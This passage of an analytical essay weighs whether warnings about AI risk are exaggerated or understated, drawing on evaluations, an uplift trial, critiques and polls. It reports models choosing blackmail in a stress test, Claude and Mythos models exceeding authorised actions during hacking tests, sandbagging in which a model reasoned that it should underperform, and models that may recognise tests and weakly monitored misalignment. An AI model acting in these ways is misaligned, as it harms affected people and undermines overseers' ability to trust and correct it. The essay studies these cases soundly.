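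They also suspect that much of the alarm comes from the cover story. A model that wavers between two conflicting instructions sounds menacing if one is to shut itself down. If the instructions conflicted over which dessert to recommend, the result would be formally the same, but nobody would worry.

OpenAI's GPT-4 had earlier become famous for deceiving a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Summerfield and colleagues note that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing because the model couldn't, but people seldom repeat these facts.

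The critique argues persuasively that the 84 per cent can't be an estimate for ordinary use, because it is the frequency of blackmail within a story that Anthropic wrote to provoke bad behaviour. But the stress test was still useful. It would have been reassuring if the model had never chosen blackmail, even with no other way out, and Anthropic learned that it often did.

The critique doesn't accuse anyone of overstating on purpose. Summerfield and colleagues believe that most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI, and that this worry, in a small, close-knit field, leads them to read too much into ambiguous results. If so, their overstatement is an honest error, like the understatement that comes from climate scientists' high standard of evidence for alarming conclusions.

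Evidence from 2026 makes the underlying worry harder to dismiss. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the UK institute's own tests, which deliberately allowed internet access. It reports that Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had authorised in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations.

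No model blackmailed anyone in these incidents. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in the first four cases they had been given false information about where they were. Still, nobody had written these tests to tempt a model into misconduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". The blackmail study had warned of something close to this, but the incidents do not make the 84 per cent figure a real-world rate.

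### Biological thresholds and 153 novices

Anthropic launched Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It wrote that it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold but could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later.

Shanghai AI Lab used comparable wording that July in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It sorted models from several countries into green, yellow and red zones, where yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release. On biological and chemical risks, it was "unable to rule out" that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said it would need more detailed work to claim anything further. That addition helps a lot because it makes clear that the phrase reflects the limits of the tests. None of the three organisations claimed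 to have shown that a model could help a novice build a weapon. The firmest public statement was Jared Kaplan's remark to a reporter about synthesising something like COVID.

A trial that began a month after the launch of Opus 4 tested part of what these organisations couldn't rule out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly gave about half of them access to AI models. Everyone could use the rest of the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to carry out harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The available models included Opus 4 without the filters that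 block dangerous requests.

| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell task, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The models therefore made no significant difference to the main outcome, though they did seem to help people get further. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and mastered the cell task about six days sooner. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

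Experts had expected far more people to succeed. Before the results were known, specialists and practised forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of people with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 per cent of those without. They overestimated both the novices and the models. They had no reason to alarm the public or persuade sceptics, so this looks like honest error. It suggests that sincere experts could overstate this danger simply because they underestimate how hard laboratory work is.

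Tests on a computer can suggest a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper calls them 4.16 times "more accurate", but this seems to be an odds ratio, since 17 is only about three and a half times 5. The exception was a long-form virology test, on which novices with AI did no better than those without.

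### Why the trial doesn't settle the risk from later models

Few people in either group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that they would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if it had tripled them. The result fits anything from a large drop in the success rate to more than a doubling.

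The models have also changed. Participants struggled with the DNA task partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. A better model could remove that obstacle even if users' laboratory skills stayed the same. Users may also get better at working with AI. Participants in the trial had four hours' training in using it, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

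Some differences between the trial and a real attack make the attack harder. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and they let participants work on the steps separately. A real novice would have to find the laboratory and materials alone and make every step work in sequence.

By September 2026 Anthropic was treating Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, CB-1. The trial provides only indirect evidence about that judgement, because it ended more than a year earlier. It provides almost no evidence about the company's November judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, the expert-level threshold for new weapons, because a study of undergraduates can't measure how much a model would help an expert.

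Some newer evidence points towards greater danger, but outsiders can't assess it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. He gave no figures in the reply, and he was defending the company's safety record. An attempt also doesn't show that the model would have made the difference between failure and success.

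The 2025 precautions were reasonable given what the companies knew, and the trial doesn't make them exaggerations. But it is evidence against any stronger claim that mid-2025 models would let an ordinary novice make a virus.

### How a dangerous model can pass a test

Understatement is harder to catch than overstatement. A company that exaggerates a danger will attract critics like Beaumont, but few people will scrutinize a reassuring report about a model they can't examine.

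The simplest cause of understatement is weak elicitation, such as poor prompting. Testers may also stop too soon. Suppose a model fails a task in all 20 attempts, and the evaluator reports that it can't do the task. A model with a 14 per cent success rate would still fail all 20 attempts about 5 per cent of the time. An attacker who used that model for another 20 attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

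Tests can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR couldn't put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged, based partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's staff were warning in a title that abilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). When a model reaches the top of a test, its score shows only the minimum it can do, but a hurried reader may take the score as the model's actual level of ability.

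A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers told a model that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. The model did worse than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another, researchers instructed a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues object that the second result shows only that models follow instructions. The objection is fair, but this kind of evidence for hidden abilities then has the same weakness as the evidence for blackmail, so it is inconsistent to dismiss one as contrived and rely on the other.

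In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged as a limitation that models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believed. A model that can recognise a test could behave well during it and differently elsewhere.

Errors about safeguards can make a risk look too low even if the capability tests are perfect. Anthropic disclosed in the same report that it had overlooked a gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, for eleven months. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), this led the company to retroactively raise its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, which it had rated "very low but not negligible" in February. If Anthropic believed at the time that the filters were working, the rating was an honest mistake, but it still reassured readers more than it should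 have.

Commercial pressure also encourages understatement, even at a company that cares about safety. Amodei argues that Anthropic's example influences its rivals far more if the company stays at the frontier, so its staff could see a delayed release as a loss for safety as well as for revenue. The company also sets its own thresholds, and it changed two of them between the February and August reports. These are reasons to want someone outside the company to check its ratings, though they don't show that anyone lowered a rating to release a model.

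### What METR found when it checked

Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) as "low", up from "very low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's opinion of the unredacted version. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

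They agreed that the risk was low, but for different reasons. They relied mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The distinction matters because reassurance based on a model's limits no longer holds once a more capable model arrives.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. That makes a reassuring report weak evidence of safety, however sincere it is. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk is high, and that the company would report "low" 95 per cent of the time if the risk were low and 80 per cent of the time if it were high. After reading "low", the reader should lower that estimate only to 8.6 per cent.

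METR saw some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, and they made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Of these cases, this one comes closest to measuring the gap between what a sender knew and what its readers could learn, and the gap made the danger look smaller. The motive is unclear, because a company might withhold such examples to protect its security or trade secrets, without intending to reassure anyone.

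In May, METR (2026) also found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated AI research was low, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. If they had, the August report understated how far automation had gone.

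Readers can't fully check METR either. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the more detailed November study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers. That reason is believable, but the public still sees little of the evidence for METR's conclusions.

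Anthropic's comments on the hacking incidents may be a more specific example of understatement. Mowshowitz reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns on AI safety, about a letter the company sent to Congress. In the letter, Anthropic said the incidents were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned ...". It later backed away from this explanation. In a post on 31 August, it blamed a security failure and two alignment problems, and noted that it had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards.

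Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the letter better. The company may have learned more between the letter and the post, in which case the letter was an early misjudgement. But it already knew that its models had these tendencies, so its letter to Congress was more comforting than its earlier documents supported.

### Did anyone overstate because they expected doubt?

In these cases and the rest of the published record, nobody says they raised a figure or strengthened their wording because they expected readers to discount the warning. OpenAI said it withheld GPT-2 because of the risk of misuse. Siegel presented the ransomware paper as a call to measure and prepare. Summerfield and colleagues attribute overinterpretation in scheming research to sincere worry, group loyalty and the wish for a striking result.

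Some of the wording is evidence against the idea that senders exaggerated to offset disbelief. A sender with that aim would have good reason to leave out caveats, yet OpenAI admitted that it might be making the wrong decision, and Anthropic explained that it had left its model no other option. Both admissions gave sceptics something to quote. The ransomware paper's summary did leave out the qualification, but a wish for attention or sales would explain that just as well.

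The motive's absence from the record isn't strong evidence that nobody had it, because people seldom write down such a reason. If they do, it is likely to be in an email or draft comment that their employer will never publish. Good evidence of the motive would be an internal estimate of 10, a published figure of 25, and an editor's note saying that nobody would act on 10.

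## The argument that warnings about AI are a sales pitch

Nobody has admitted to inflating a warning about AI because they expected doubt. Many critics suspect a simpler motive, which is that danger sells.

The dispute intensified in September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon had insisted that this was "not a marketing stunt", but several writers replied that it worked as marketing anyway.

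### The argument step by step

In its full form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI companies gain when investors and customers think their products are powerful.
2. A warning that a product could cause a catastrophe makes it seem powerful.
3. Companies would therefore issue such warnings whether or not the danger was real.
4. So their warnings are no evidence of danger.

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) states the second premise this way: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He adds that AI is enormously expensive, that its business model is still speculative, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public at trillion-dollar valuations. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx (2026) argues that stories of rogue AI attract press coverage and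 impress investors, and that the greater threat is the companies' effect on the environment.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls such warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour thinks the danger also serves as a reason to build AI, because conscientious developers can say they must build it before reckless ones do.

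Most of these critics don't hold the third premise. Serazio says the risks can be real and that the warnings are part of the pitch "intentional or not". Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. In a discussion summarised in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), Kirsten Korosec, an editor at the news site TechCrunch, says that many of the people giving warnings are sincerely worried, and that the warnings still show off what the models can do. Marx's headline comes closest to an allegation of a deliberate scheme, but Marx opens the essay by asking readers only to treat the industry's warnings with some caution.

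A sincere warning that also helps sales is still evidence of what well-informed people believe. The warnings are worthless as evidence only if companies would have issued them even without believing them.

### How well danger sells

AI companies gain from seeming powerful. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $380 billion, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026). In the same article, the former technology executive Steve Dowling called alarming talk by chief executives "part fundraising", though Axios added that the executives might simply be honest.

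Whether a warning makes a product more attractive depends on what the warning is about. A company that says its model can find unknown security flaws is advertising a skill, but saying that the model ignores instructions gives a business that wants help answering emails a reason to choose another product. Sean O'Kane, another TechCrunch editor, made this point about an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thought it looked less like polished publicity than like a company that didn't fully understand what its models were doing.

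Korosec suspects that investors may pay more for a dangerous model anyway, because they take danger as a sign of technical leadership. She may be right, but neither she nor the other critics offer a measurement. An experimenter could show investors the same test results with and without a warning and ask what they would pay.

Serazio observes that hundreds of billions of dollars have been invested in AI since an open letter called for a pause in its development in March 2023. This timing doesn't show that the letter attracted the money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, as a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investment and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry.

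Other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* recalls that US cigarette companies responded to evidence about smoking in 1953 by asking for more research, and calls the AI executives' approach "radically new". The difference fits the sales-pitch argument, because being deadly doesn't make a cigarette better, while a system able to overpower humanity would presumably be good at other things. But the fact that so few industries have tried frightening people suggests that it isn't an easy way to sell.

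### Who else gives the same warnings

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the danger seriously, disputes the third premise. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he calls the stories about corporate motives "clearly false". He argues that people with nothing to sell are as worried as the companies, and that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. He also thinks such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

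Alexander's main evidence about outsiders is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented at big AI conferences. Over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted safety research to get more priority. Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Yann LeCun, the third, says he isn't worried, even though he runs a $3 billion AI company and would also have a reason to give warnings if they helped sell AI.

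These replies have weak points. Alexander says outsiders are "just as concerned" as company staff but gives no comparable survey of staff. He counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to speak about the danger. People who are independent of the companies may also have ties to others with an interest in the issue. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), rich backers from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade leading institutions to worry about existential risk from AI. That money helped create careers in universities and think tanks as well as in AI laboratories. But it seems unlikely to explain the answers of more than half of 1,580 conference speakers, and a large number of worried outsiders is enough for the argument against the third premise.

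The leaders' early statements are good evidence that they didn't invent the danger to sell a product. In October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry, Dario Amodei discussed with other AI safety enthusiasts whether a superintelligence could destroy humanity. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared competing developers would neglect safety and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. Nine years later, he publicly asked rival companies to slow down together.

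It is harder to tell whether Sam Altman's early remarks were a sales pitch. Capital Brief quotes him as telling a conference in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies". OpenAI's founders started the company that year, and Seymour points out that they did so partly because they feared what Google's DeepMind might do with AI. The worry came before OpenAI had a product, but it was also part of the case for founding the company.

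Alexander therefore refutes the claim that the warnings are a fabrication, but Serazio never made that claim. Alexander doesn't show that companies ignore investors when they word their warnings. A person who has sincerely held a belief since 2013 can still repeat it when doing so is most profitable, or describe it more vividly than the evidence warrants.

Anthony Ha, a third TechCrunch editor, objects that no checkable calculation supports Hubinger's figure of "more than 10 per cent". Giving the figure isn't exaggeration if Hubinger believes it and presents it as his opinion, but letting readers think someone had measured it would exaggerate the evidence.

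### Motive and truth

Even if every premise of the argument were true, it would not show that the danger is small. A warning that a company would issue whether or not the danger was real should not change a reader's estimate of the danger, just as a flag from an evaluator who flags every model should not. A reader who lowers her estimate because the company has something to sell is treating its warning as evidence of safety, and the argument gives her no reason to do that.

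A company with a motive to warn about AI is usually still somewhat more likely to do so when the danger is real, so its warning is weak evidence of danger. Test results or the opinions of people outside the company should count for much more.

Thomas Edison had a commercial motive when he campaigned against alternating current in the 1880s, because he sold direct current and his rival George Westinghouse sold alternating current. Edison still seems to have believed his own warnings, and overhead wires in New York did kill people. Readers who dismissed him because of his motive would have missed a real danger, even though he was wrong about which system to build.

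The same caution applies to people who say the danger is overblown. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reject predictions of catastrophe in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their company, Mechanize. Their critics say the company's work will destroy the world, so they have a reason to want those critics to be wrong, as LeCun does, but that doesn't make their arguments bad.

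### Regulation and distraction

Alexander thinks the most popular version of the argument is about regulatory capture, where companies shape regulation to suit themselves. If AI is too dangerous for most people to build, governments might license a few large companies and shut out the rest. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) writes that people start to suspect this when companies call for rules that would raise their rivals' costs.

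Self-interest of this kind is common, and the danger can still be real. A large drug company may welcome expensive safety trials because small rivals can't afford them, and the trials still catch harmful drugs. The motive is a reason to examine who would pay for a proposed rule, but it doesn't show that no rule is needed. Official attention can also hurt the company that attracts it, as it did when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend two models in June.

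Jones believes that AI could help build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, and complains that constant hyperbole makes such dangers harder to believe. His complaint is close to the hypothesis that exaggeration causes excessive discounting, but he offers no evidence that the public has become less worried.

Another variant is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias, job losses and pollution. *Examining Popular Arguments* separates the claim that this talk has effects such as increasing hype and investment, or giving company leaders a prominent part in the debate, from the claim that these effects draw attention away from present harms. It questions each causal step. Investment could rise without anyone neglecting present harms, and companies have their own reasons to care about harms that damage their brands.

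*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about current harms. The review notes that this does not settle whether institutions redirect money, expertise and regulators' attention. Distraction is more plausible in institutions than in individuals, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings.

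### Actions that cost something

A warning is more believable if the sender also does something that costs more than she would gain by looking sincere, because that would make no sense unless she meant it. Suppose looking responsible is worth $10 million to a company. A delay that costs $5 million would pay for itself even if nobody there believed in the danger. A delay that costs $30 million makes sense only if the company values the extra safety at more than $20 million.

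The clearest examples are individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Once they had given up their shares, neither could profit from a rise in their value. Both may have gained fame or a new career, but their resignations are still strong evidence that some insiders are sincere. They are weak evidence of what most insiders think, because people who resign in protest are bound to be more worried than the average employee.

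Companies' own sacrifices are harder to judge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, estimated in its December response that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

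That figure measures the delay's effect on the world, not its cost to Anthropic, so critics would be wrong to take it as proof of an empty gesture. Six weeks could be expensive for a company racing its rivals and still make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous model. The delay could also improve safety if staff use the time to fix problems. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which lowers the cost, but it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which probably raises it. Outsiders can't tell whether the total cost exceeds the value of looking responsible to investors during a share offering.

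OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that the Wall Street Journal had described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This looks less like advertising than Anthropic's delay does, because customers learned that a finished product was unreliable. But an unreliable model is also a worse product, so a company that cared only about sales might have held it back too. OpenAI limited its loss by releasing a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

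None of these actions shows that the danger is real. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, but he values Coxon's thread for revealing what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

### The record of earlier warnings

Jones complains that AI leaders have warned of imminent disaster for years and that none has occurred. Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount such predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

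One writer who shares the worry about AI looked for the failed predictions by asking on Twitter for any specific forecast of an AI catastrophe that had since proved false. No reply met that standard. The writer admitted that the method was weak, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were sympathetic. Still, the people making the accusation had a strong incentive to produce an example, and the articles the writer checked didn't cite one either.

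Several famous warnings made no prediction that could have failed yet. The 2023 letter called for a six-month pause but did not claim that existing models were an immediate danger. In the same year, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no date by which extinction might occur. Hinton expected that year that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, so his prediction cannot be proved wrong before 2043. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it was concerned about spam and fake news, not extinction.

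Some proposals in the replies do look excessive in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, suggested strict requirements for a class of models starting at 10²³ computing operations in training, although companies had already released models above that level. The activist group StopAI had reportedly demanded that every model above the same level be deleted.

The writer argued correctly that a proposed rule isn't a prediction, since the cost-loss rule can justify a precaution against an unlikely danger. But evidence can still weaken the case for a proposal. Anyone who wants to delete a useful model must think the danger is large enough to justify losing it, and years of harmless use are evidence against that belief.

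A record may contain no failed predictions because it contains no testable ones. Barnett and colleagues' title makes that complaint, and it has some force. The writer replied that if AI able to overpower humanity hasn't appeared within about ten years, it will be fair to say that the worriers cried wolf. That deadline would at least test predictions about when the capability will arrive.

### Why good capability forecasts don't settle the danger

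Forecasts of what AI can do have been checked much more often. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public were furthest off. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. Todd himself had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 per cent by September.

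Company leaders slightly overestimated progress, which a sales motive could explain. But a reader who had discounted their forecasts to the superforecasters' level would have been further from the truth than one who accepted the leaders' forecasts.

This is a good reason to take the companies seriously about capabilities. It says much less about catastrophe, because a forecast of catastrophe combines two judgements:

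P(catastrophe) = P(the capability arrives) × P(catastrophe, given the capability)

Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a certain capability will arrive by 2027. One thinks that, if it arrives, there is a 20 per cent chance it will cause a catastrophe, and the other thinks the chance is 1 per cent. Their overall forecasts of catastrophe are therefore 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent. If the capability arrives, these rise to 20 per cent and 1 per cent. Both forecasters should then be more worried, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 20, and the capability's arrival isn't evidence for either estimate because both thought it equally likely.

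The second judgement depends on other things, such as how good the safeguards are, what attackers want and whether models pursue aims of their own. People can underestimate capabilities and overestimate harm at the same time. The specialists who predicted the results of the trial with 153 novices expected far more of them to complete the laboratory work than actually did, while most forecasters in that period were underestimating AI.

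### Whom the public believes

Polls from 2026 suggest that many Americans distrust AI companies but still worry about AI. If the sales-pitch argument had persuaded the public, people who distrust the companies should be unmoved by their warnings. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73 per cent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47 per cent were therefore in both groups.

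*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which only 26 per cent thought that AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. Earlier in the year, Slingshot Strategies (2026) asked people whether they trusted Elon Musk to manage the risks he warns about. Many were impressed by his warnings, but most didn't trust him to do this, and several pointed out that he was building AI himself. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters that compared their belief in the danger with the political priority they gave it.

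| Poll, 2026 | Belief in the danger | Trust or priority |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | 73% concerned about a threat to human survival | 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders |
| Politico, September | About two-thirds see at least a "moderate" chance that AI could destroy humanity | 26% call the leaders' warnings a marketing stunt |
| The Argument, May and June | 27% think extinction likely | 6% put AI among their top two issues |

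These polls don't measure exactly how much people discount the warnings, because few warnings include a number and "moderate" could mean almost anything. But the answers don't suggest that the public discounts them too much. In the Politico poll, 17 per cent were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, which sounds far more confident than Hubinger's estimate.

The Argument's poll points to a different problem, which is that more than nine in ten voters who thought extinction likely didn't rank AI among their top two issues. That group was a quarter of all voters polled. They may think there is nothing they can do, or care more about this month's rent. If people already believe the warnings, making them stronger wouldn't help. Consistent with this, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme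 in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective.

Who gives the warning still seems to matter to some audiences. In July 2026 the research firm Engagious played focus groups a script that said people should worry about an AI catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face attack, and participants who might otherwise have dismissed the danger as fearmongering found it plausible. This suggests that an event persuades sceptics better than an executive's opinion. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script, didn't assign people to versions at random, and reported no sample sizes.

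People say they would rather hear from academics. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. University researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety, though one adult in five trusted nobody. People who knew least about AI's current abilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. Stated trust is an imperfect guide to belief, however, since clients in the dot experiment followed advice they distrusted.

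Coxon's resignation seems to test whether the response to a warning depends on who gives it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that his warning drew 142 million views on X and led many members of Congress to call for new rules, although Amodei and others had said similar things for years. Readers may have believed him because he had given something up, but Axios attributes the response to tone and timing, and the Hugging Face attack had already made the danger seem less remote.

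A proper test would give people the same warning but randomly attribute it to a company, a former employee, a university or a government institute. In an online experiment on AI's environmental impact, the message had about the same effect whether it came from a scientist or a journalist, but neither source was selling AI.

There is even less evidence about officials, and their inaction is easy to misread as disbelief. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reported that 64 per cent of Americans held that view and that President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. An official with that fear could fully believe a warning and still oppose a slowdown.

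## Reporting practices that make a warning easier to believe

A sender who expects readers to doubt her does better to publish evidence they can check, or to ask someone they trust to check it, than to use stronger words. She can also accept a penalty for misstatements, or give a probability instead of raising an alarm.

### Evidence that readers can check

In cheap talk, the sender can say anything. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied the opposite case, in which a sender can hide what she knows but can't lie about it. Kartik treats the two cases as the ends of a range that runs from no penalty for lying to a prohibitive one.

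Suppose a developer has a test result for a new model, anywhere from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely dangerous), with every value equally likely. It wants readers to think the model is safe. If it publishes nothing and readers draw no conclusion from that, they will guess 50. But then any developer with a result below 50 would gain by publishing it, so only those with results above 50 would stay silent. Readers who realise this will guess 75 when they see nothing, which gives developers with results between 50 and 75 a reason to publish. The guess then rises to 87.5, then to 93.75. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone publishes except a developer with the worst possible result, and readers take silence to mean 100.

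How readers should interpret unpublished test records depends on what the evaluator wants. If the evaluator is known to favour alarm, readers should conclude that the records weren't very alarming.

Unravelling requires readers to know that a result exists and to think hard about why they can't see it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable, as the theory predicts, but many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what was withheld and needed repeated feedback to learn. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and those who expected less suspicion withheld more.

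Even moderate trust in a developer's silence can badly mislead readers. If readers assume a danger score of 60 whenever a developer publishes nothing, every developer with a result above 60 will keep quiet. Those results average 80, so readers will underestimate the danger by 20 points. Readers of AI evaluations have little chance to correct this error, because they rarely find out what a developer left out.

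A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". An AI developer could publish its list of planned tests before starting and later mark each one as reported, withheld or not run. Without such a list, few readers of a 200-page system card will notice that a test is missing.

Publishing the evidence also makes overstatement easier to catch. Critics could rebut the MIT ransomware paper in detail because it listed the eight gangs and the number of attacks by each. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Anthropic added that neither attack affected any system in production. If an attack recovers secret keys in a few hours, anyone with the code can confirm that it works. Experts have to work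 harder to check a claim that an attack has become somewhat faster when it is still too slow for anyone to run to the end.

Evaluators can't back up a warning by publishing the evidence when the evidence is itself dangerous. For example, they can't publish a model's working instructions for a pathogen to prove that the model can write them.

### When the evidence has to stay secret

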